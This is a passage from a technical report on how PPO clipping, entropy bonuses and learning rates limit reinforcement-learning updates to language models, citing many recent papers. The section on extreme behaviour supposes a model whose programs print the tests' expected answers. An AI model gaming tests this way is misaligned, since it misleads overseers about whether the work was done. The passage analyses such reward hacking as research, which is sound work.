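Clipping didn't prevent the collapse. While the rank was high, it had no clear relation to how far the probability ratios went past the limit. Near the collapse, the ratios below the lower limit became extremely small.

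Moalla and colleagues explain the failure with a toy case in which the last layer has shrunk to a single number, which is 2 in one situation and 1 in another. In both situations, the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the first action has a positive advantage. The same weights control the choice in both situations, and increasing them has a stronger effect where the number is 2.

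1. The first situation reaches the upper limit, a probability of 0.60, and its samples stop pushing.
2. The second situation is only at 0.55, so its samples continue to push the shared weights.
3. When the second situation reaches 0.60, the first has reached 0.69, a ratio of 1.38.

If the number in the first situation were 5, its probability would reach 0.88. A richer network represents different situations more separately, so a step for one has less effect on another.

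Moalla and colleagues see no evidence for Wang and colleagues' suggestion that optimizer momentum explains the alignment between samples. They argue that poor representations cause it, at least near a collapse. To test this, they penalized changes in the layer's inputs from one policy to the next. Ratios then exceeded the limits by less, and the collapses stopped in two games where they had been among the worst. This supports their explanation, but the experiments used small networks, none of which had the transformer architecture or normalization layers common in language models.

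### Rare and common tokens

At any given point, most tokens in a language model's very large vocabulary are unlikely. PPO's limit on probability ratios affects rare and common tokens very differently.

In the earlier example from Qi and colleagues, one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and another's falls from 0.99 to 0.80. If the first token has a positive advantage, its own samples stop pushing its probability up at 0.00012, well short of 0.01. The second token's ratio is still inside the clipping range at 0.80, so if its advantage is negative, its samples keep pushing its probability down, even though the fall from 0.99 is already nineteen times as large as the first token's full rise.

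Tokens that are already very likely have no effective upper limit. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08. Any token with a probability above 0.83 can rise to 1 without leaving the clipping range.

In both papers, clipping mainly affected low-probability tokens. In *DAPO*, the tokens that reached the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, most clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15, and removing the limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made a 1.7-billion-parameter model learn considerably faster.

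Clipping's strict limit on rare tokens may seem desirable to someone worried about edge instantiation, because a strange solution that the model almost never tries can gain very little probability from its own samples in one update. But useful reasoning steps can also begin as rare tokens, so researchers who want faster learning see this limit as a defect, and several recent methods loosen it.

### Limiting how much probability moves

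Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which replaces the ratio test with a test of distance. It removes a token's gradient only if two conditions hold:

- the update is moving the token's ratio further from 1, in the direction its advantage favors;
- the distance between the old and new distributions at that token exceeds a threshold, δ.

Computing the exact total variation distance over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability instead. For the two tokens above, this is 0.0099 and 0.19, so a threshold of 0.1 would allow the first change and stop the second. A more detailed version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about equally well. Both versions can underestimate the distance but never overestimate it.

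The first test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually solve all of them. DPPO came close to a perfect score. Methods without a trust region collapsed, despite a very small learning rate. MiniRL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, collapsed too. It clips ratios, but computes them from probabilities that the training program recalculates instead of the probabilities that produced the answers. DPPO also collapsed when Qi and colleagues switched it to the recalculated probabilities.

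They then looked for the updates that caused the collapse. Starting from a method without limits, they blocked only updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded answer by more than 0.5. These made up at most 0.5 percent of all updates, but blocking them stabilized training. Blocking only reductions larger than 0.8 did not. This result supports limiting how much probability an update can move, since the damage came from a few very large reductions.

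In larger tests, Qi and colleagues trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO learned faster than GRPO did with DAPO's clipping limits, and it scored higher on AIME, a mathematics competition. It also raised the reward faster and further in two experiments with a learned reward model. In these experiments, a more accurate limit on each update therefore allowed more optimization of the training reward, even when that reward only approximated what people want.

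DPPO has some of the same limitations as clipping. It removes gradients but doesn't pull the policy back, so updates from other tokens can still push a distribution past the threshold. It also lets the probabilities of rare tokens grow by a much larger factor than clipping does. With a threshold of 0.1, a token's probability could rise a thousandfold in one update, from 0.0001 to 0.1.

### Other ways to set the limit

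*DAPO* keeps the ratio test but uses separate limits, 0.2 below and 0.28 above. The higher upper limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further, which helps preserve entropy. For a token with probability 0.01, though, the upper limit rises only from 0.012 to 0.0128. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because a looser one could let the probabilities of some tokens fall to zero. Adding the higher upper limit to a partly improved version of GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38 percent, and the complete recipe reached 50 percent.

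GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) uses one ratio for a whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and keeps or clips the answer as a unit. Large changes to individual tokens can cancel out in this mean, because ratios of 100 and 0.01 multiply to 1. Averaging also shrinks the effect of any single token. In a 1,000-token answer, one token with a ratio of 100 raises the mean only to about 1.005 if the other ratios are 1, so the permitted range has to be far narrower than PPO's.

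CISPO instead caps the ratio used to weight each token's gradient, but each token still contributes a gradient in the same direction however far its probability has moved. Qi and colleagues argue that this ignores the trust region altogether. In their tests, CISPO collapsed on the 1,460 problems and in one of the larger experiments, though they were comparing it with their own method.

Mao and colleagues' method, CPPO, starts from DPPO's distance test and adds the position-dependent limits and the budget described in the previous section. They report that CPPO had the best average AIME scores at every model size they tested. The budget applies to drift within one answer and resets for each new answer.

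| Method | What it limits | What happens past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | Each action's ratio, usually 0.8 to 1.2 | The sample loses its gradient |
| DAPO | Each token's ratio, 0.8 to 1.28 | The token loses its gradient |
| GSPO | The geometric mean of an answer's token ratios | The whole answer loses its gradient |
| CISPO | The weight on each token's gradient | The weight stops growing, but the token still pushes |
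| Quadratic penalty | Each action's ratio | The gradient pulls the ratio back |
| DPPO | The estimated distance between distributions at each token | The token loses its gradient |
| CPPO | The same distance, weighted by position, and its average over the answer so far | The token loses its gradient |

In the third column, "loses its gradient" applies only to a sample whose update would move the probability ratio further outside the clipping range. Like TRPO, all of these methods measure change from the policy that produced the current batch. GRPO's original objective also includes a KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy. *DAPO* omits that penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from its starting point and doesn't need the restriction.

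## What does an entropy bonus limit?

An entropy bonus limits how much a policy concentrates its probability on a few actions. It pulls the policy toward choosing evenly among all actions, not toward the policy that training started from. In language-model training, the right strength for the bonus is hard to find. A model can also keep its entropy high while using the same strategy in every answer.

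### The bonus and its origins

The bonus adds the policy's entropy, averaged over the situations it meets, to the training objective:

objective = expected reward + τ × average entropy

The coefficient τ is the amount of reward that one nat of entropy is worth. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Cen and colleagues, 2021) credits the entropy bonus to a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng. A3C, a 2016 algorithm that runs many copies of an agent in parallel, includes the bonus, and it is optional in PPO. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained without the bonus can become nearly deterministic too soon and keep reinforcing its early choices even if better actions exist.

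Maximum-entropy methods, such as soft actor-critic, make entropy part of the main goal. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the ordinary entropy bonus favors varied choices in situations the policy has already met, while a maximum-entropy method also credits earlier actions for leading to situations where later choices will be varied.

### The policy that the bonus favors

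Consider a single choice among several actions with known rewards. Moving a little probability from action *a* to action *b* changes the objective in proportion to

[reward(*b*) − τ ln p(*b*)] − [reward(*a*) − τ ln p(*a*)]

At the best policy, no such move helps, so the two brackets must be equal for every pair of actions. It follows that

p(action) is proportional to exp(reward/τ)

The starting policy doesn't appear in this formula. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C earn rewards of 0.4, 1 and 0. With τ = 0.1, the best policy answers B 99.75% of the time, A 0.25% and C 0.005%. These figures would be the same if the model had begun by answering C almost every time.

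The entropy of a choice among *n* actions equals ln *n* minus the KL divergence from the policy to the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. An entropy bonus therefore penalizes distance from the uniform policy. Zhan and colleagues treat a penalty on distance from a reference policy as a separate case, which a later section covers.

The probability that the best policy gives the highest-earning action depends on the number of alternatives as well as on τ. Suppose one action earns 1 and all the others earn 0.

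| τ | Best action's share with 1 alternative | With 100,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Over 99.999% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.15% |

With τ = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, each alternative is 22,000 times less likely than the best action, but 100,000 alternatives together take 82% of the probability. The relative likelihood depends only on the reward gap divided by τ, so τ = 0.001 has the same effect when the gap is 0.01.

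*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) derives the same formula for a model rewarded for giving the answer it already gives most often, and the measured shares match it to three digits. The bonus determines only how far the leading answer dominates, whether that answer is right or wrong. Raising the sampling temperature, another common way to make answers more varied, doesn't limit this dominance. The paper proves that if training also computes its probabilities at the higher temperature, the change only alters the speed of learning.

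### Why training lowers entropy

Without a bonus, reinforcement learning usually makes a language model more certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain this with an approximation for small steps:

change in entropy ≈ −step size × covariance(log-probability, advantage)

The covariance is positive when actions the policy already favors tend to have higher advantages. This version of the formula applies to the natural policy gradient, which changes each action's score in proportion to its advantage. For the ordinary policy gradient, the formula uses the advantage multiplied by the action's probability.

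Suppose a model answers X 90% of the time and Y 10%, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If X is correct, the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its reward is 0.198. A step of size 0.1 should then lower entropy by about 0.0198 nats, and the actual drop is 0.0194, from 0.325 to 0.306. If Y is correct, the covariance is −0.198 and the same step raises entropy to 0.345. With more steps, entropy keeps rising until the model answers Y half the time, and then it falls.

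A pretrained model's high-probability answers are often right, so the first case is common. Cui and colleagues found larger covariances on prompts that the model usually answered correctly. *STARE* (2026) adds a reason specific to GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Most sampled tokens were already likely, so rewarding a good answer mainly reinforces likely tokens.

Training on a bad answer has the opposite effect and raises entropy, because it mainly makes likely tokens less likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the two effects separately in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model. The model's entropy ended at 0.015 nats per token when it was trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and at 0.88 when it was trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages.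 Normal training, which uses both positive and negative advantages, ended at 0.018.

Chance may also lower entropy. If two answers are equally good, a batch can favor one by chance, and the model then samples and reinforces that answer more often. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that such errors accumulate over many updates and are one of the main causes of falling entropy. In its experiments, entropy fell more slowly with methods that estimate advantages with less noise.

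### Does higher reward have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on math and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or a penalty toward a reference policy. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and then approached zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores happened in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

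They found that a simple curve fitted the relation between the two:

test performance = −*a* × exp(entropy) + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and its training data. As entropy falls from 0.5 to 0, exp(entropy) falls from 1.65 to 1, so performance rises by 0.65*a*. Entropy cannot fall below 0, so the curve predicts a maximum performance of *b* − *a*. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve. Cui and colleagues caution that other researchers saw different patterns with other models and data.

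Jin and colleagues tested whether improvement requires a loss of entropy. They used an adaptive bonus, developed by He and colleagues, that switches on when entropy falls below a threshold and grows stronger while entropy stays below it. With the threshold set at the model's original entropy, 0.37, the score on the AIME 2024 competition reached 34%, compared with 31% without the bonus. Cui and colleagues' curve may still describe training without such a bonus, but not every improvement requires a loss of entropy.

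The relation also varied by task. As entropy fell, scores tended to rise on a coding benchmark (a rank correlation between entropy and score of −0.89) but fall on an instruction-following benchmark (0.63).

The covariance formula also did less well in this re-examination. Cui and colleagues had plotted the covariance against the change in entropy in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the two curves looked very similar. Jin and colleagues recorded both quantities in five training setups and found only weak correlations. They suspect the optimizer is the reason, because the formula assumes plain gradient steps, but engineers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter.

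The approximation can also be inaccurate for large steps. For the three-answer update at the start of this report, the ordinary-gradient version predicts that entropy will rise by 0.009 nats, but entropy falls by 0.009 nats. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why entropy tends to fall than for predicting how a particular update will change it.

### How clipping changes entropy

PPO's clipping has a side effect on entropy. The upper limit mostly holds back rare tokens, which tends to lower entropy, while the lower limit protects rare tokens, which tends to raise it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed both effects in small Qwen2.5 models, with real rewards and with random ones. Random rewards give the model nothing to learn, so they help isolate the effect of clipping.

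Jin and colleagues varied the limits with four gradient steps per batch. The accuracy figures are averages over five math benchmarks.

| Allowed ratios | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 (default) | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.54 | 44.0% |
| 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No limits | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Raising the upper clipping limit, as *DAPO* does, left the model with 30 times as much entropy as the default limits did. Removing clipping also left more entropy than the default, so in this experiment the default limits made the policy more certain. Accuracy changed little in comparison.

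Taking more gradient steps on each batch amplified the changes in entropy. Under the default limits, final entropy was 0.118 with one step per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the higher upper limit, extra steps made entropy rise faster.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every probability ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, one update can't lower or raise the entropy in any situation by more than 20%. As the previous section showed, clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratios stay in that range. Even when they do, the limit applies to each update separately, so ten updates could remove 89% of the entropy.

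Petrenko and colleagues also traced part of the entropy loss to rounding. Many training programs store log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called BF16, which makes the measured ratios too high on average. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which has the opposite effect to *DAPO*'s change. Computing the ratios at full precision removes this bias.

### Adding a plain bonus to a language model

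An entropy bonus is meant to counter falling entropy, but several groups have struggled to find a coefficient that works. Of the four that Cui and colleagues tried, 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. The fourth, 0.005, kept entropy stable but didn't improve on the other methods they tested. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, 0.001 reduced the loss of entropy, while 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows a run with a coefficient of 0.05 in which the policy degraded into choosing uniformly at random.

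*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answers. An Atari game has about ten actions, and a random one usually leaves the game playable. A language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which are wrong at any given point. The bonus raises the probability of each wrong token only slightly, but the total increase can be large, as in the table with 100,000 alternatives.

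Mistakes then accumulate over the length of an answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, 60% of 512-token answers avoid this, but only 1.7% of 4,096-token answers do.

Huang and colleagues' experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fit this account. On math problems, weak bonuses improved accuracy when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried reduced accuracy once the limit reached 4,096. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must write an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target, a bonus of 0.01 lowered accuracy from 64% to almost zero with a 512-token limit.

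*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* describes how an entropy bonus favors tokens that are less likely than average, even in answers that the grader marks as wrong. The bonus doesn't distinguish the unlikely tokens that are worth trying from the rest.

### More selective controls

Recent methods try to preserve useful variety without spreading probability over the whole vocabulary. Huang and colleagues apply the bonus only to plausible tokens, either the two most likely ones or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. Their method outperformed both ordinary PPO and the plain bonus. They call the set a trust region, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves, because the method picks the set from the current model's scores and the set can change as the model changes.

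Other methods act on the tokens that cause entropy to fall. Cui and colleagues found that the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method removes the gradient from a few high-covariance tokens, and their KL-Cov method penalizes changes to the probabilities of such tokens. KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven math benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 38.6% to 40.6%.

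The choice of tokens may matter less than this suggests. When Jin and colleagues removed the same share of tokens at random from those with positive advantages, average math accuracy was about the same as with Clip-Cov, although entropy was lower (0.058 compared with 0.21).

Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods that steer entropy toward a target. REPO adjusts the advantages, and ADAPO adjusts the upper and lower clipping limits separately. Models trained this way performed better and were easier to train on a second task. In their runs, models that kept more entropy throughout training tended to score higher, while differences in entropy that appeared only in the last steps hardly mattered. Cui and colleagues, however, saw no relation between performance and the entropy level their methods maintained.

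*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the entropy bonus only after entropy has collapsed. The paper trains research agents that can search the web and inspect images over 75 rounds of tool use. In some runs, entropy dropped sharply while reward was still well below what the agent could achieve, and the agent kept repeating nearly identical searches. When entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped rising, the method returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. It doesn't start with a strong bonus because that can interfere with learning from early successes.

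### Entropy surges in agents

Entropy doesn't always fall. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) trained language-model agents to do household tasks in a text-based simulation and to shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell at first, then rose sharply and fell again, and in many runs this cycle repeated.

They explain the cycle as follows.

1. The agent learns the required format for its actions, which concentrates probability on valid ones.
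2. Successful and failed attempts now look very similar in the network's internal representations, so an update that discourages a failure also makes successes less likely. The distribution flattens and entropy surges.
3. The flatter policy produces more varied attempts, which interfere with each other less. Training can reinforce the successful ones again until the attempts become too similar and the next surge begins.

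When entropy surged, reward often stagnated or fell. The agents also repeated sentences more often and selected product features that didn't appear on the web page. Some of these habits persisted after entropy came down, and they accumulated over later cycles.

Wendi Li and colleagues then added a training term that separates the network's representations of successful and failed attempts. One Llama model's success rate had collapsed to zero under ordinary training, but it reached 80% with the extra term. This supports their explanation and resembles Moalla and colleagues' finding that PPO's limits fail when a network represents different situations in nearly the same way.

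### Does high entropy prevent extreme behavior?

An entropy bonus can reduce extreme behavior when ordinary solutions far outnumber extreme ones and earn nearly as much. Suppose a task has 1,000 ordinary solutions that earn 1 and one extreme solution that earns 1.1. With τ = 0.1, the best policy chooses the extreme solution only 0.27% of the time. Without the bonus, it would choose it every time.

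That protection depends on the extreme solution being only slightly better and having few variants. If its reward were 2 instead of 1.1, the best policy would choose it 96% of the time. If its reward were still 1.1 but it came in 1,000 equally good variants, the best policy would choose one of them 73% of the time. Yudkowsky's microscopic smiling faces would probably fail both conditions, since they would score far higher than happy people and could be arranged in a vast number of ways.

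Variants are a problem for language models because the same strategy can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model writes 1,000-token programs. Half of them solve the task, and the other half just print the tests' expected answers. The choice between these strategies contributes at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy of a whole program, or about 0.0007 nats per token. If training removed every program that solves the task, average entropy could fall by only that much, and one additional even choice between two variable names in each program would make up for it.

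Measurements linking entropy to diversity mostly concern wording. Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in a model's answers. Answers can contain many distinct word sequences even if they all take the same approach.

Entropy can also reflect variety in a model's reasoning, as well as in its wording. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was higher at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and that rare solutions and self-correction tended to appear when entropy was high. In Tai and colleagues' agents, low entropy accompanied a narrow set of searches. A sharp fall in entropy can therefore be a sign that a model has stopped trying alternatives. High entropy is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether the alternatives differ in strategy or whether any of them is what the designers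 intended.

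## Does a small learning rate keep a model near its starting point?

A small learning rate limits how far each weight can move in one gradient step, but the limit on total movement grows with the number of steps. Over a long run at a constant rate, that limit can exceed the size of most weights. In practice, reinforcement learning usually moves a language model's weights much less than that, but even a small change in them can greatly change the model's behavior.

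### How Adam sets the size of a step

In plain gradient descent, each step equals the learning rate times the gradient, so a gradient ten times as large makes the step ten times as large. Most language-model training instead uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and moves the weight by

step = learning rate × average gradient ÷ √(average squared gradient)

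If a weight's gradient is always 5, Adam's averages of the gradient and its square are 5 and 25, and the step equals the learning rate. A constant gradient of 0.005 gives the same step. If the gradient alternates between 5 and −5, its average is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. The step size therefore depends on how consistent the gradient is, and the learning rate is roughly the largest step.

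The exact maximum depends on two settings, β₁ and β₂, the fractions of each average that Adam carries over from one step to the next. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) give a bound of 3.16 times the learning rate for the default values of 0.9 and 0.999. They say a weight reaches it only if its gradient has been zero at every earlier step. With β₂ = 0.95, which is common for language models, their bound is the learning rate itself.

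Both figures are too low, the first by more than half. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, give a maximum step of 7.27 times the learning rate for the default settings and 1.16 times for β₂ = 0.95. They tested the default settings on 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a series of large ones. The steps grew to 6.57 times the learning rate by the twelfth large gradient, because the average gradient adjusts faster than the average of its square. They expect the steps in real training to stay close to the learning rate or below it, but haven't measured this directly.

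Kingma and Ba compare the cap on Adam's step size to a trust region around the *current* value of each weight. That region moves with every step, so it doesn't hold the weight near its starting value. They suggest using the cap to choose a learning rate large enough to reach a good solution in the steps available. AdamW adds weight decay, but this pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their starting values.

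### Why gradient clipping adds little

Gradient-norm clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. In plain gradient descent, this caps the length of the step. Adam largely cancels the effect. If clipping cut every gradient to a tenth of its size throughout training, the numerator and denominator of Adam's formula would shrink by the same factor, so its steps would stay the same.

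Clipping does help with an unusually large gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and one batch produces a gradient of 100. Plain gradient descent would take a step 100 times the usual size. Adam, with default settings, would take a step 3.3 times the usual size. Clipping the gradient to 1 would keep the step at its usual size. If the outlier were −100, Adam without clipping would move the weight in the wrong direction for about 20 steps. Clipping therefore mainly reduces the effect of one bad batch on later steps, and it doesn't limit how far the weights can move in total.

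### Adding up the steps

If each step moves a weight by no more than the learning rate of 0.000002, 100,000 steps can move it by up to 0.2. Miahi and Belilovsky measured the weights of five language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median size of a weight ranged from 0.0098 to 0.0177, so 0.2 is 11 to 20 times the median. In every model, at least 95% of the weights were smaller than 0.056.

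Most runs are much shorter. Miahi and Belilovsky trained for 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, which could move each weight by up to about 0.0012, or 7 to 12% of the median weight. By contrast, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 10,400 steps. At a learning rate of 0.000002, a run of that length could move each weight by up to about 0.02, which is more than the median weight in any of the five models.

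A weight travels the full distance only if every step is full-sized and in the same direction. If each step went up or down at random, 100,000 steps would typically move it only about 0.0006. It moves much farther when the reward consistently pushes it in one direction.

Engineers often lower the learning rate during training, and the total then depends on how fast the rate falls. The table gives this total for four schedules that all start at 0.000002, where *k* is the step number.

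| Learning rate at step *k* | Total after 1,000 steps | Total after 100,000 steps | Final ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.002 | 0.2 | None |
| Divided by √*k* | 0.00012 | 0.0013 | None |
| Divided by *k* | 0.000015 | 0.000024 | None |
| Cut by 0.1% each step | 0.0013 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Only the last schedule, a geometric decay, has a finite total, which is the starting rate divided by 0.001. Dividing by *k* gives a total with no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that reaching 0.01 would take about e^5000 steps. In practice, dividing by *k* is the strictest of the four schedules.

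Even when a learning rate schedule limits how far the weights can move, the limit applies to only one pass through the schedule. If engineers start a new round of training with a fresh schedule, the weights can move the same distance again. Some training uses a constant learning rate, as Thinking Machines did in its experiments.

### Small learning rates without PPO's clipping

A low learning rate can keep each update small even without PPO's ratio clipping. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots on eight tasks with ordinary PPO and with a version that did not clip ratios, value estimates or gradients. They tuned the learning rate separately for each version, which gave 0.0003 for ordinary PPO and 0.00008 for the unclipped one. Each update took 320 gradient steps in ten passes over a batch.

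The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small for both versions on all eight tasks. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' view that the size of PPO's updates depends heavily on the optimizer. PPO without clipping may have failed in Wang and colleagues' experiments partly because their learning rate was too high for it.

A small learning rate replaced clipping less fully when Garg and colleagues reused each batch more often. With 20 or 30 passes over each batch, successive policies stayed close, but reward fell, and training became unstable at 30. Beyond 30 passes, successive policies often diverged. A very small learning rate also didn't prevent collapse in Qi and colleagues' language-model tests.

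Garg and colleagues measured the distance between consecutive policies, so their results don't show how far the policies ended up from where they began.

### How much do a language model's weights change?

Several groups have compared the weights of language models before and after reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In the models they examined, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged (86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

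But a fixed threshold is unreliable because these models store weights in the 16-bit format BF16, where the gaps between neighboring values are wider for larger weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, allowed for this and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged. The two lowest figures, 36% and 38%, came from versions of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for an especially long time, more than 3,000 steps.

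Even the weights that look unchanged may have moved a little. Near 0.01, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a step of 0.000003 covers about a twentieth of the gap. Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight, where small steps accumulate. If a weight starts exactly on a BF16 value, its rounded value changes after about ten such steps in the same direction.

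Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same after any one step, although about 99% of the gradients were not zero. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five training setups. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a test that used 32-bit weights throughout. Performance was the same, but the changes were no longer confined to a subset of the weights. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make small changes to almost every weight, and rounding hides most of them.

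Rounding can also stop small steps from accumulating. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), which studies robot-control models, reports that training without a 32-bit copy of the weights lost 96 to 99.95% of the weight changes at a learning rate of 0.00001. In that case, a low learning rate would keep many weights at their starting values only because rounding erases their updates.

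The measurements still show that most weights move far less than the learning rate allows. A weight of 0.01 whose rounded value is unchanged has moved by less than about 0.00003, even after hundreds or thousands of steps. Most of its steps must have been very small or must have canceled out.

One reason may be that the model trains on its own answers, which already have a fairly high probability. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own correct answers also left about 90% of the weights unchanged. Gradient clipping and a KL penalty made little difference.

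Training runs that start from the same model also tend to change some of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five such runs, which used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance, where 1 means identical sets. They argue that the structure of the pretrained network steers the changes toward particular places, and that rounding makes this pattern more visible.

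These small movements result partly from the low learning rate. When Zhu and colleagues raised it, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 0.000005 made GRPO unstable, so engineers already have a practical reason to keep the rate low.

### Learning with very few parameters

Training only a few parameters can produce large improvements. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix a correction that is the product of two much thinner matrices. At rank 1, the correction is one column multiplied by one row.

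Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of math problems and found that rank-1 LoRA, which trained only 3 million parameters, reached the same peak performance as training all 8 billion. They explain this by arguing that policy gradient training provides roughly one bit of information per answer. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each would then supply at most 320,000 bits, which a small adapter can easily hold.

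In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO while adjusting only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. The model's accuracy on the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached 83%.

The gains extended to harder problems. Training just the 13 parameters raised the average score on six math benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion. Llama models needed more parameters for similar gains, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, training the 13 parameters may mostly have brought out abilities the model already had.

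*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea that a simple correction is enough. Adapters with less than 0.5% of the original models' parameters were trained on just 100 problems to imitate models that had already been through reinforcement learning. They matched the trained models' accuracy on two math benchmarks. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), plain gradient descent performed at least as well as AdamW while changing only 0.02% to 0.46% of the weights.

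A model trained with few adjustable parameters can still move far in weight space. Each of Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters controls a fixed pattern of changes across whole weight matrices, so adjusting one can change many weights. The adapter restricts the directions in which the model can move, but not how far it can move in those directions.

Learning rates for adapters and full training aren't directly comparable. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA adapters was about ten times the best rate for training all the weights.

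### Why small weight changes can have large effects

The effect of a weight change depends on its direction. In the last layer of a language model, each token's score is a sum of several thousand internal signals, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose there are 4,000 signals, each equal to 1 or −1, and training changes every weight by 0.001, about a tenth of a typical weight. At a learning rate of 0.000002, that change takes at least 500 full-sized steps.

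If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel and the token's score typically changes by about 0.06, which would move a probability of 1% to about 1.1% or 0.9%. If every change matches the sign of its signal, each weight still moves the same distance, but the score rises by 4 and the token's probability rises from 1% to 36%, assuming the other tokens' scores stay the same.

Gradient steps move the weights in directions that change the policy's behavior, rather than in random directions. TRPO's Fisher matrix accounts for how much each direction changes the policy, whereas a learning rate does not. Large weight changes can also have no effect. For example, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weight matrices without changing its outputs.

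*RL's Razor* tested whether the size of a weight change predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities. Three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some models forgot a lot after small weight changes, and others changed more without forgetting. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

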